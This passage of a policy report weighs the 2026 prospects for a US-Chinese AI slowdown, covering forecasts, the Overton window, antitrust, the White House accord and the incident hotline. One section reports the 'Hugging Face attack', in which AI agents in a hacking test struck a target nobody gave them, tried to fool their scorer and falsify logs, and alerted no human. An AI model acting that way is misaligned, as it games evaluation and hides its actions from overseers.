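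The second wording is stricter because a government can sign a treaty without becoming a party to it, as the United States did with the nuclear test ban in 1996. The drop may also reflect six months of news, or the opinions of a few people in a small group. Under either wording, a treaty that only monitored AI would count, even if it slowed nobody down.

Play-money prediction markets on Manifold have covered stricter agreements. In March 2026, *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* gave a 23% chance of a formal halt, with serious enforcement, by the end of 2033. *AI singularity props* gave a 6% chance of an American-Chinese agreement before 2027 that restricted frontier research to reduce the risk of extinction. Both markets had only about ten traders. A year earlier, *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs* gave a 5% chance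 that an international pause on large training runs would be in effect at the start of 2028.

| Date of forecast | Source | Event | Deadline | Chance | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Metaculus | US and China sign a treaty that controls or monitors AI development | 2030 | 35% | 19 |
| August 2025 | Metaculus | US and China are party to such a treaty | 2030 | 16% | 22 |
| March 2026 | Manifold | US and China agree to restrict frontier research because of extinction risk | Before 2027 | 6% | About 10 |
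| March 2026 | Manifold | Enforced international moratorium | End of 2033 | 23% | About 9 |
| June 2026 | Metaculus | US and China agree to limit frontier AI | Before 2029 | 9% | 144 |
| July 2026 | 80,000 Hours | Plan A or something like it | None given | 5–20% | Plan A's authors |
| August 2026 | Lawfare | Plan A | None given | 18% | Kokotajlo |

If the 23% chance of a moratorium were spread evenly over the years to 2033, the chance of one before 2029 would be about 9%, which matches the Metaculus figure for a looser agreement. The 6% for 2026 alone looks too high by comparison. Small markets often overprice long shots, and in early December no such agreement existed.

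All the forecasts from Metaculus and Manifold predate the Hugging Face hack and the AI companies' calls for a slower pace. According to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's next meeting by mid-September. Forecasters would probably give higher numbers now.

At a two-day workshop, professional forecasters from Metaculus and AI policy specialists judged that the US was unlikely to take meaningful policy action before 2027, but more likely to do so if an AI incident occurred first.

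In an interview recorded on 3 August for the legal affairs site Lawfare, the host said that the Hugging Face hack had led Kokotajlo to raise his estimate for Plan A from 15% to 18%. Over the same period, Kokotajlo cut the chance of what his team calls Plan D, in which the United States does not slow down at all, from 30% to 20%. Plan A gained only three of the ten points that Plan D lost, so the rest must have gone to other outcomes, such as a short American slowdown without China, an attempt to hold China back by force, or a complete shutdown.

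Kokotajlo was also encouraged by a petition in which about 1,000 employees of AI companies asked for governments to have the power to slow AI development and to coordinate this internationally. OpenAI and Anthropic broadly endorsed it. He wants Plan A to happen, which may bias his estimate, though 18% is still low. He also told 80,000 Hours that he sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even with Plan A. Together, these estimates imply about a 15% chance that the world adopts the plan and avoids total catastrophe.

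Prediction markets on whether a single company will pause are a poor guide to whether developers will coordinate. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) reported those odds on 10 October. In June, Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* showed a 13% chance that at least one of four developers would do so before 2027. Under the rules published by Kalshi, the exchange behind that contract, pausing work on any one model could be enough, so a halt of a few weeks like OpenAI's with Astra might count, even though every competitor carried on.

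The forecasts still differ from the precedents, mostly on speed. A 9% chance before 2029 implies that a first agreement between rivals, over a technology both consider vital, might take effect faster than almost any earlier agreement. The Washington treaty and the partial test ban show that this can happen, but they needed an unusually bold offer and a near-war, respectively. Kokotajlo's 18% seems high unless something similar happens with AI.

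### Why the countries' chances should not be multiplied

People often argue that a global pause is practically impossible because too many governments would have to choose it. If ten countries must agree and each has a 20% chance of wanting to, multiplying those chances gives 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million.

Multiplying the probabilities that each government will pause is a mistake, because their decisions aren't independent. The governments would see the same evidence about whether people can control AI, and most of them would dislike the same outcomes. Anything that persuades one government to pause is likely to move the others too.

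Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI produces a warning nobody can dismiss. Each country is 90% likely to want a pause after such a warning and 2.5% likely to want one otherwise. A given country's overall chance is still 20%, but the chance that all ten want a pause is now 0.2 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 7%. The table also shows a weaker warning, which makes each country 70% likely to want a pause, with each country's overall chance kept at 20%.

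| How the decisions are related | Two countries agree | Ten countries agree |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4% | 0.00001% |
| A shared warning makes each 70% likely to agree | 10% | 0.6% |
| A shared warning makes each 90% likely to agree | 16% | 7% |

The sceptics are partly right. Governments answer to different people, so a warning that frightens American voters might not impress the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. One country's restraint can also encourage another to race, because each country has more to gain from racing as its rivals drop out. The middle row shows that ten-way agreement is rare even when the shared reasons for it are fairly strong. This is a reason to start with as few countries as possible. The group would have to include the United States, China, and the countries that make advanced chips and chipmaking equipment.

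A treaty can also be designed to take effect only once enough countries have joined. The Chemical Weapons Convention required 65 countries to ratify it first, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty required the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 others. Under a rule like this, a country can commit to a pause without risking being the only one to pause. The rule has to be chosen carefully, though, because it can let a single country block the treaty. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires ratification by all of 44 named countries, and several have blocked it for 30 years by not ratifying.

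Shared reasons also mean that the chance of an agreement could change suddenly. Suppose an undeniable warning has a 20% chance of arriving before 2029, and the United States and China have only a 1% chance of reaching a deal without one. For the overall chance to be 9%, the chance of a deal after a warning must be about 41%. Someone who accepts these numbers should expect little progress until a warning arrives, then a great deal within a few months. Kokotajlo raised his estimate by only three points after the Hugging Face hack, so he evidently did not consider it such a warning.

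## Which measures are politically available in December 2026?

The American and Chinese governments have agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents, and the White House has persuaded six companies to arrange audits of their safety controls. Some leading developers want mandatory testing of new models, but President Trump resists new safety rules. Neither government has backed a limit on how capable AI may become.

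People often describe what is politically possible at a given moment using the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians can support without looking extreme.

### The Overton window

Joseph Overton of the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a free-market think tank, developed the idea of the Overton window in the mid-1990s to explain what think tanks are for. Russell (2006) is the center's earliest published account of it for general readers.

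Russell imagines a yardstick with every possible policy on an issue marked along it, from one extreme to the other. Only the policies within one range are politically possible at any time. Politicians who support policies outside that range risk losing their seats, so most stay inside it, even if they think a policy outside it would be better. Overton concluded that a think tank should try to change what the public accepts, and spend less effort lobbying for particular policies.

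His usual example was schooling in Michigan. In the 1980s a politician there could suggest small changes to home-schooling rules, but could not seriously propose charter schools, which are publicly funded but run independently. As people learned about the alternatives, charter schools became safe to support. The other end of the window moved too, and politicians who wanted to take the new freedoms away ran into trouble.

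Overton ordered policies by how much freedom they left people. According to Lehman (2009), then the center's president, he drew the scale vertically so that nobody would confuse it with left and right. The commentator Joshua Treviño later proposed the better-known scale, which runs from unthinkable through radical, acceptable, sensible and popular to policy. Treviño's scale measures how well people receive an idea rather than how much freedom it would leave them, so a strict measure can be popular and a mild one unthinkable.

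The model relies on electoral pressure, so it applies poorly to the two leaders whose consent a global slowdown most needs. Xi Jinping does not face voters, and the US constitution bars Trump from a third term. Trump still faces some pressure since, as Russell notes, politicians also want to leave their party strong for a successor.

The idea is also hard to test, because its supporters can say that any proposal that fails was outside the window and that the window moved for any that succeeds. The Mackinac Center itself acknowledges that the window does not describe everything about politics. The changes it describes can also be very slow. The center's *What Is the Overton Window* gives the example of tougher drunk-driving laws, which campaigners needed decades to win in all 50 states. If superintelligence is only a few years away, what politicians will accept now matters a great deal.

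### Popular, acceptable and doable

"Politically possible" can mean that the public supports a measure, that officials will accept it, or that someone has the legal and practical means to carry it out. AI measures often meet one of these conditions but not another.

Public support for restraint was already broad before the hacks of 2026. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that promotes American competitiveness, surveyed 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025. 80% said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then develops more slowly, while 9% said it should develop AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer rules.

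In a Future of Life Institute poll of 2,000 American adults in September and October 2025, 64% said that developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. The institute campaigns for the majority position, and people can easily favour waiting for proof of safety when a question does not mention the downsides of waiting.

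Both polls are more than a year old, and neither question asked whether the United States should hold back if China did not. The polls also don't show whether the issue decides people's votes, and a politician loses little by ignoring a majority that votes on other things. Still, 80% of respondents favored rules, and the only federal result so far is a voluntary accord, so officials have done much less than the public wants.

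Trump is the main reason. After Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, Trump called fear of AI a "hoax", according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. He also asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. His view of the AI race has not changed much since. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* reports that he said at the signing that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place.

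Trump's opinion matters more than any poll because of his legal powers. He can veto a law, and Congress needs two thirds of both houses to override him. A formal treaty needs two thirds of the Senate, but a president can make a weaker kind of agreement alone, as Barack Obama did with Iran. The next president can abandon it, as Trump did. Trump's term ends in January 2029, a few weeks after Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research. On that forecast, any agreement the US makes in time would almost certainly need his signature.

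The table places six measures on Treviño's scale by how officials in Washington treat them. The placements are judgements, and most could reasonably be one step higher or lower.

| Measure | Standing | Main supporters | Main opponents | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-Chinese incident hotline | Policy | Trump, Xi and the US Treasury secretary | None prominent | Agreed in September, with no published rules for using it |
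| Voluntary audits | Policy | Trump and six companies | Critics who want binding rules | Companies to hire auditors by 31 December |
| Mandatory testing, with power to block a model | Acceptable | Anthropic, with OpenAI also wanting a federal framework | Trump | Proposals, but no federal law |
| Legal limits on AI that improves itself | Radical | Amodei | Trump | An outline, with a regulator to set the details |
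| Joint US-Chinese ceiling on capability | Close to unthinkable | No government, though OpenAI wants an industry ceiling and Amodei a speed limit that includes China | Trump, with Beijing suspicious of American calls to slow down | Neither government has proposed it |
| Ban on superintelligence | Radical | A few members of Congress | Trump and the leading developers | A bill, proposed in September |

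The ban is stricter than the joint ceiling but has better political standing, because one senator can sponsor a ban alone, while a ceiling needs two rival governments to act together. Measures therefore don't necessarily become politically available in order of strictness, and starting with milder ones may not lead to stricter ones.

### What the companies have promised

Anthropic has asked for stricter rules as it has come to think they are achievable. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei explains that the company had earlier concentrated on measures such as transparency laws and chip export controls because they "felt like all that was possible". He now wanted independent testers to examine powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could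 block a model that failed, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

In his September essay, Amodei went further and asked companies to slow down. He proposed three steps. First, Anthropic would immediately give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He attributed the change to AI's growing role in building AI and to the attack on Hugging Face.

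The heads of the other leading companies quickly backed him. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" and that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported him, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Altman also promised to let in outside evaluators, which is the easiest of the three steps because a company can do it alone without slowing its work.

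Even this step has been harder than it sounded. Mowshowitz thinks it is good that the companies are admitting evaluators, but says they have not provided the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it was postponing the initial training of its next large model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei attributed the delay to a higher standard of safety rather than any particular incident. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), dozens of engineers have moved from capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees are following. Anthropic also says it has fixed over 18,000 internal security vulnerabilities. Smaller research projects continue, and Amodei will extend the delay if he is not satisfied by January.

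WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is between 12% and 23% of a 6 to 12 month lead. But Lifland estimates, as described earlier, that such a delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the research goes on. Both can be true, since a company can give up a good deal commercially without slowing the field by much.

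The delay is also difficult to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. The company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock market prospectus on 26 October, among the risks to investors. The writer thinks something was postponed, because a false statement in a prospectus has legal consequences. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay. Index funds were also due to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought, but they clearly did not panic about the six-week delay.

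Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for capability research has a similar weakness, because safety research is exempt and the company decides what qualifies.

Dave Karpf, a critic of the industry, agrees with Amodei that competition makes AI more dangerous. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks why the company winning the race should help set the race's rules. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replies that those supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. He adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale.

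The two men disagree less than this suggests. Amodei also says that only a law can make every company comply, and that nobody should treat self-regulation as a complete solution. They differ on what to do until a law exists. Voluntary steps can test methods that a law might later require, but they can also give politicians an excuse to wait.

### Why companies cannot simply agree to slow down

American antitrust law makes part of Amodei's second step risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among rivals to release weaker products later looks a lot like a promise to limit output.

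Safety is not a reliable defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous structures. The Court replied that arguments against competition itself should be made to Congress.

On 21 September, nine days after Amodei's essay, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit claiming that the four companies had coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming their paying subscribers. The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies made an agreement. Several chief executives publicly praised the same essay, but that is not obviously an agreement, because the law lets each company decide for itself to slow down, even if it hopes that others will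 follow.

Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, and his plan includes an antitrust waiver. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before working on safety, according to the Associated Press. Altman is right about what a company can do alone, since it needs no permission to hire evaluators, improve its security or postpone its own model. Amodei is right about a shared limit on the rate of progress, which could violate antitrust law.

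*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". A broad exemption could help a few dominant companies protect themselves from competition. Congress could avoid much of that danger by setting the limit itself. Companies could then obey a law instead of making a deal with each other, and American courts generally protect competitors who lobby together for a law. The legal obstacle to a slowdown is therefore much smaller if Congress acts, but Trump's veto is a political obstacle.

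### An accord without penalties

Washington had been moving towards some oversight before September. Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI at the start of June, and Amodei welcomed it as a small step towards a larger role for government. OpenAI published its own plan for federal rules the next day, and Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had drafted a Great American AI Act, according to *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). In August the White House called in the main companies to clear up confusion about its rules for frontier models. The White House was not publishing these rules, which smaller developers disliked, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026).

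The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, is at least public. Mascellino describes its four layers:

1. Controls inside the company monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

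Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but House Speaker Mike Johnson described it as a statement of principles and voluntary commitments. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord has no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026).

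A meeting between administration officials and the companies on 3 December produced some dates. CNA (2026) reports that by 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for controls that stop models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum internal standards in place, and will "aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee.

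This is progress, because it will soon be possible to say whether a company has kept its promises. But a company could meet every deadline and still train the most dangerous model in the world as fast as it can. Companies choose and pay their auditors under the accord, just as they choose and pay their financial auditors. For financial audits, though, the law sets the standards, and an American regulator inspects the firms that audit public companies. The accord's auditors report to a committee of the board, and no regulator oversees them.

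The signatories accept that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". An auditor who publicly refused to approve a company's controls in January would give Congress something specific to act on. If the auditors approve every company's controls and the public never learns why, the accord's main effect will have been to delay a law.

### Who would write the law?

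Amodei's November essay outlines a federal law with five parts. Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it, before using it internally and before selling it. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models, and evaluators would work inside the companies. The law would also hold back the most powerful models and limit AI systems that build their successors.

One of these limits is the 60-to-90-day wait before a new model can help build its successors. The regulator could extend it. For the last part, Amodei considers a cap on the compute that companies use to improve capabilities. He prefers to block the training or release of models that exceed a level of ability set by a regulator and lack good enough safeguards.

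OpenAI replied within hours, proposing the rising ceiling on capability discussed earlier. The two proposals differ politically because Amodei says who would enforce his limits, whereas OpenAI does not explain what the government would do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Critics see self-interest in all of this. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, for example by making them too expensive for smaller competitors. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) thought that Anthropic's leaders were sincere and that the dispute was about the nature of the technology. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya similarly said in September that Amodei's plan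 would stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic.

A company can sincerely believe in rules that also help it, so the terms it proposes are better evidence than its sincerity. Amodei wants states to be free to pass stricter laws, and he does not want compliance with federal rules to protect companies from lawsuits. A company that only wanted to protect itself would ask for the reverse. However, a bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked in October, and a company lobbyist then promised revisions covering whether federal rules would override state laws. Legislators should therefore give more weight to the final text than to the essays.

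A few members of Congress want to go much further. In early September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Smartmania's *Šéf Anthropicu varuje* reports that it would prohibit superhuman AI and pause the development of advanced models until a new federal regulator existed. Companies that evaded the ban could be liquidated, and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. In November Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause and a ban, and said neither could wait until 2027.

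Bills that have not passed will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so supporters of a ban will have to reintroduce it. The new Congress will have fewer Republicans after the party's losses in November, but if Trump vetoed a ban, overriding him would still take many Republican votes as well as nearly all the Democratic ones. A testing law seems more feasible, because the companies that would have to obey it have asked for one and Trump could present it as the next stage of his accord.

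### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The main results on AI came from the September meeting, where the governments set up a Super Intelligence Dialogue to discuss risks and benefits and agreed on a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

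Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the American government's broadcaster, that before a hotline could work, each country would have to make its AI companies report serious incidents to the government. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other, and probably hire technical staff. He thought an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country would probably qualify. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

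Before the November meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The article also reported that Trump had been reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead.

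Accounts differ on what the leaders agreed to in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails". On television the same week, Bessent described a narrower agreement that humans must always take part in military decisions made using AI. According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks includes that agreement. The White House did publish a statement in November 2024 that Xi and President Biden both wanted humans to keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers more decisions, but either government could easily deny it.

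China's own account is friendly and general. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) says the two countries will draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi told Trump they should communicate more about AI's safety risks and make sure AI always remains under human control.

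During the same trip, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. He also said that people have to watch the technology and be careful with it. These statements are consistent if he wants each country to manage its own AI and warn the other when something goes wrong, which would rule out a shared limit.

Other American policies make Beijing suspicious. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Amodei's plan likewise seeks China's cooperation on safety while keeping China short of chips. Alberto reports that Beijing called Amodei's September essay a "Cold War playbook", and the state-run Global Times called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and keep American dominance.

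A column in The New Indian Express applies Roussel and colleagues' model of the race to this problem. Amodei expects the leader to slow down while the follower keeps racing, so he wants export controls to stop the follower from catching up. In the model, the follower stops racing once it believes a catastrophe would be severe enough. The column concludes that sharing evidence about incidents may do more for an agreement than restricting chips, although Amodei's essay discusses sharing evidence much less. Export controls still have a purpose if China will race regardless of the evidence.

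This makes the hotline useful outside emergencies too. If it carried detailed reports, Chinese officials could see evidence of AI systems escaping control without relying on an American company's public statements. They might still suspect a trick, and each side will want to hide anything that reveals its methods.

Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. AI chips and export controls remain among their biggest disputes, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, so AI is a less likely subject for a quick deal than farm exports.

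### Which steps would restrain anyone?

To prevent a catastrophe through global coordination, a measure would have to be binding, international, open to outside checks, and strict enough to limit what AI can do. The table applies these four tests to the steps governments and companies have taken so far.

| Step | Binding? | Checked by outsiders? | International? | Limits capability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
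| State transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois | Yes | Partly, through disclosure | No | No |
| Evaluators inside companies | No | Yes, with incomplete access | No | No |
| Anthropic's six-week delay and 14-day wait | No | No | No | Slightly |
| White House accord | No | By auditors the companies hire | No | No |
| US-Chinese incident channel | No | No | Yes | No |
| Spoken agreement on military decisions | No | No | Yes | No, it concerns how armies use AI |

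None of these steps clearly passes more than one test. They could still be useful, since evaluators who have learned to work inside a company could later enforce a law, and officials who have exchanged incident reports may find it easier to negotiate. But together they do not produce a slowdown. Only one step holds back capability at all, and the single company that chose and measured it can end it by itself.

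A law that required testing and allowed dangerous models to be blocked would meet three of the four tests inside the United States. It would change more than any other measure with a realistic chance in the next Congress. It would not bind China, but it would give American negotiators a working system to offer as an example and let China see that the United States was restraining its own companies.

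If Trump refuses even that, Congress could begin with a federal law requiring companies to report serious AI incidents. California and New York have already passed similar requirements, and the signatories of the White House accord would find it awkward to object. The law would not slow anyone down, but it would supply the information needed for the hotline, which Trump has already agreed to.

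## What widens the range of acceptable measures, and should advocates stay within it?

In 2023 hardly anyone who ran a leading AI company wanted to slow down. By September 2026 several of them did.

| Date | Who | What they asked for | How leading companies responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute, in an open letter | A six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | None agreed |
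| March 2023 | Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Time*, magazine | An indefinite worldwide shutdown of large training runs | None agreed |
| September 2025 | Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | An international ban | None agreed |
| October 2025 | The Future of Life Institute, in its *Statement on Superintelligence* | A ban until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence is safe and the public wants it | No chief executive of a leading company signed |
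| July 2026 | More than 1,000 employees of AI companies | Government help in developing the tools to slow automated AI research | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |
| September 2026 | Dario Amodei | Slower progress, starting now | The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind agreed |

The executives never accepted Yudkowsky's shutdown. They came to support something much milder, under the new name of "pacing".

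### What changed the executives' minds

The early campaigns may have helped by making the idea familiar, but the only evidence for this is that they came first. Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. In an interview that Cappelen and colleagues quote, he said that governments can make industries do what they want in an emergency, but that with AI there was so far only "a line on a graph". Elon Musk's position had to change less, since he signed the 2023 letter, although he also founded xAI that year.

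Anthropic's position began to shift before the Hugging Face attack. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that on 4 June 2026 the company said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, because AI systems might soon build their own successors. Fortune (2026) also reports the condition that several well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop on the same terms.

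The attack came in July, during an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* describes what two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research found when OpenAI let them investigate. The agents had already worked out how to get every answer in the test, but they wrongly believed an automated scorer would check whether they had solved the problems honestly. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for ways to fool the scorer. Agents also tried to falsify the records of what they had done. At most six considered alerting a human, and none did.

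Of the events of 2026, this attack has the clearest link to a change of position. Amodei names it as one of the two reasons for his September essay, and worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after the attack, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

The link to the employees' petition is weaker. The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI progress* notes that the petition appeared days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, but the text of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) doesn't mention the attack and bases its case entirely on the prospect of automated AI research. The petition's wording probably mattered more. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*,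 points out that it asks for preparation rather than a slowdown, avoids the word "pause", and doesn't spell out the threat to human survival. People who disagreed about all three could therefore sign. Even so, on the first evening the signatories made up about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's, so the petition is better evidence of the views of senior researchers, who signed in large numbers, than of the workforce as a whole.

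Jacob Coxon's warning reached lawmakers. On 8 September he resigned from Anthropic after four months, gave up his shares, and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance above 10% within ten years. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) reports that lawmakers called for new rules that week in response to Coxon, and that the reaction was broader than after earlier warnings from AI company staff. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress were calling for urgent action.

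Amodei's essay followed four days later, but Coxon is not one of the two reasons Amodei gives. OpenAI's chief scientist had called for voluntary slowdowns two days before Coxon resigned. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, explained that the company's main way of checking on its models, reading their written reasoning, was becoming less reliable. NDTV (2026) reports that Altman had raised the idea of voluntarily slowing down in late July. Coxon may have affected when the executives spoke, but they were already moving toward supporting a slowdown. Coxon credited "warning shots like the Hugging Face attack", according to WYSO.

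Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest that the real motive could be how fast Anthropic and OpenAI are spending investors' money. A slowdown that everyone joined would save on training. But Altman also postponed OpenAI's share sale, which would have raised money, and The Tribune's *Can't let egos get in the way* (2026) quotes him giving safety as the reason. A company with weak accounts might also want to delay showing them to investors, so the postponement doesn't settle which motive is real, and both could be.

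### Accidents as a route to a ban

Cappelen and colleagues consider accidents one of three ways humanity might come to ban dangerous AI research. An accident could convince people that the danger is real. It could also give rival governments an obvious place to start, such as a ban on the specific capability that caused the harm.

Small accidents are common but rarely lead to bans. A huge one would persuade nearly all the survivors, but it is much less likely, and a big enough accident would itself be the catastrophe. For each size of accident, the chance of getting a ban this way is the probability that the accident happens multiplied by the probability that it then leads to a ban. The numbers here are invented.

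| Size of accident | Chance it happens in time | Chance it then leads to a ban | Chance of a ban by this route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |
| Medium | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Large | 2% | 80% | 1.6% |

With these figures, most of the hope lies with medium-sized accidents, and the total is still only about 6%.

Cappelen and colleagues add that, whatever the accident's size, the AI must clearly have caused it and there must be no easy fix. People will be tempted to blame human error or to assume that engineers can correct whatever went wrong. The Hugging Face attack meets the first condition well, since the agents chose a target that nobody had given them. It meets the second poorly, since OpenAI responded by changing its infrastructure, testing and monitoring, as a company would if it thought the problem was fixable. The Indian Express reports that the attack also prompted leading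 figures in the industry to argue for AI models that anyone can download, which is almost the opposite of tighter control.

A near-accident might be enough to widen the range, if people can see how close they came. METR's Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". This was her personal judgement of how the agents behaved. Nobody was hurt. The attack helped persuade Amodei but not the president. Sanger and Volz report in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* that when a reporter asked Trump about human extinction on 10 September, he said his concern was failing to win at AI.

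There are historical examples on both sides. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of passenger airships, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island badly damaged the American nuclear industry, though it injured no one. But cars kill more than a million people a year and air pollution kills about seven million, and governments still allow cars and most sources of air pollution. Cappelen and colleagues note that none of these lessons has lasted close to the thousands of years their kind of ban would need.

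Countries also learn different lessons from the same accident, which makes a global agreement harder to reach. After the Fukushima meltdown in 2011, Germany closed all its nuclear plants, while China paused approvals for new ones and then went back to building them. The Covid pandemic killed people everywhere, yet the members of the World Health Organization didn't adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025, and the United States stayed out. An AI accident that frightened only one of the two leading powers could lead to a strict law in that country without stopping the race between them.

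### Why a shock needs a plan

The political scientist John Kingdon studied how issues suddenly become urgent in Washington. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he drew on 247 interviews with people involved in American health and transport policy. He concluded that three things develop largely separately: problems that people notice, proposals that specialists work on, and politics, such as elections and the national mood. A major change becomes possible when all three come together, which Kingdon called a policy window. He found that these windows usually close quickly, because officials may feel they have dealt with the problem or the public may lose interest.

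The economist Milton Friedman argued in a 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom* that only a crisis produces real change, and that what people do in a crisis depends on "the ideas that are lying around". He concluded that reformers should keep their proposals ready until the politically impossible becomes inevitable. Dawn Song of Meta made a similar argument when she signed the employees' petition, saying that nobody can reliably build these capabilities during a crisis.

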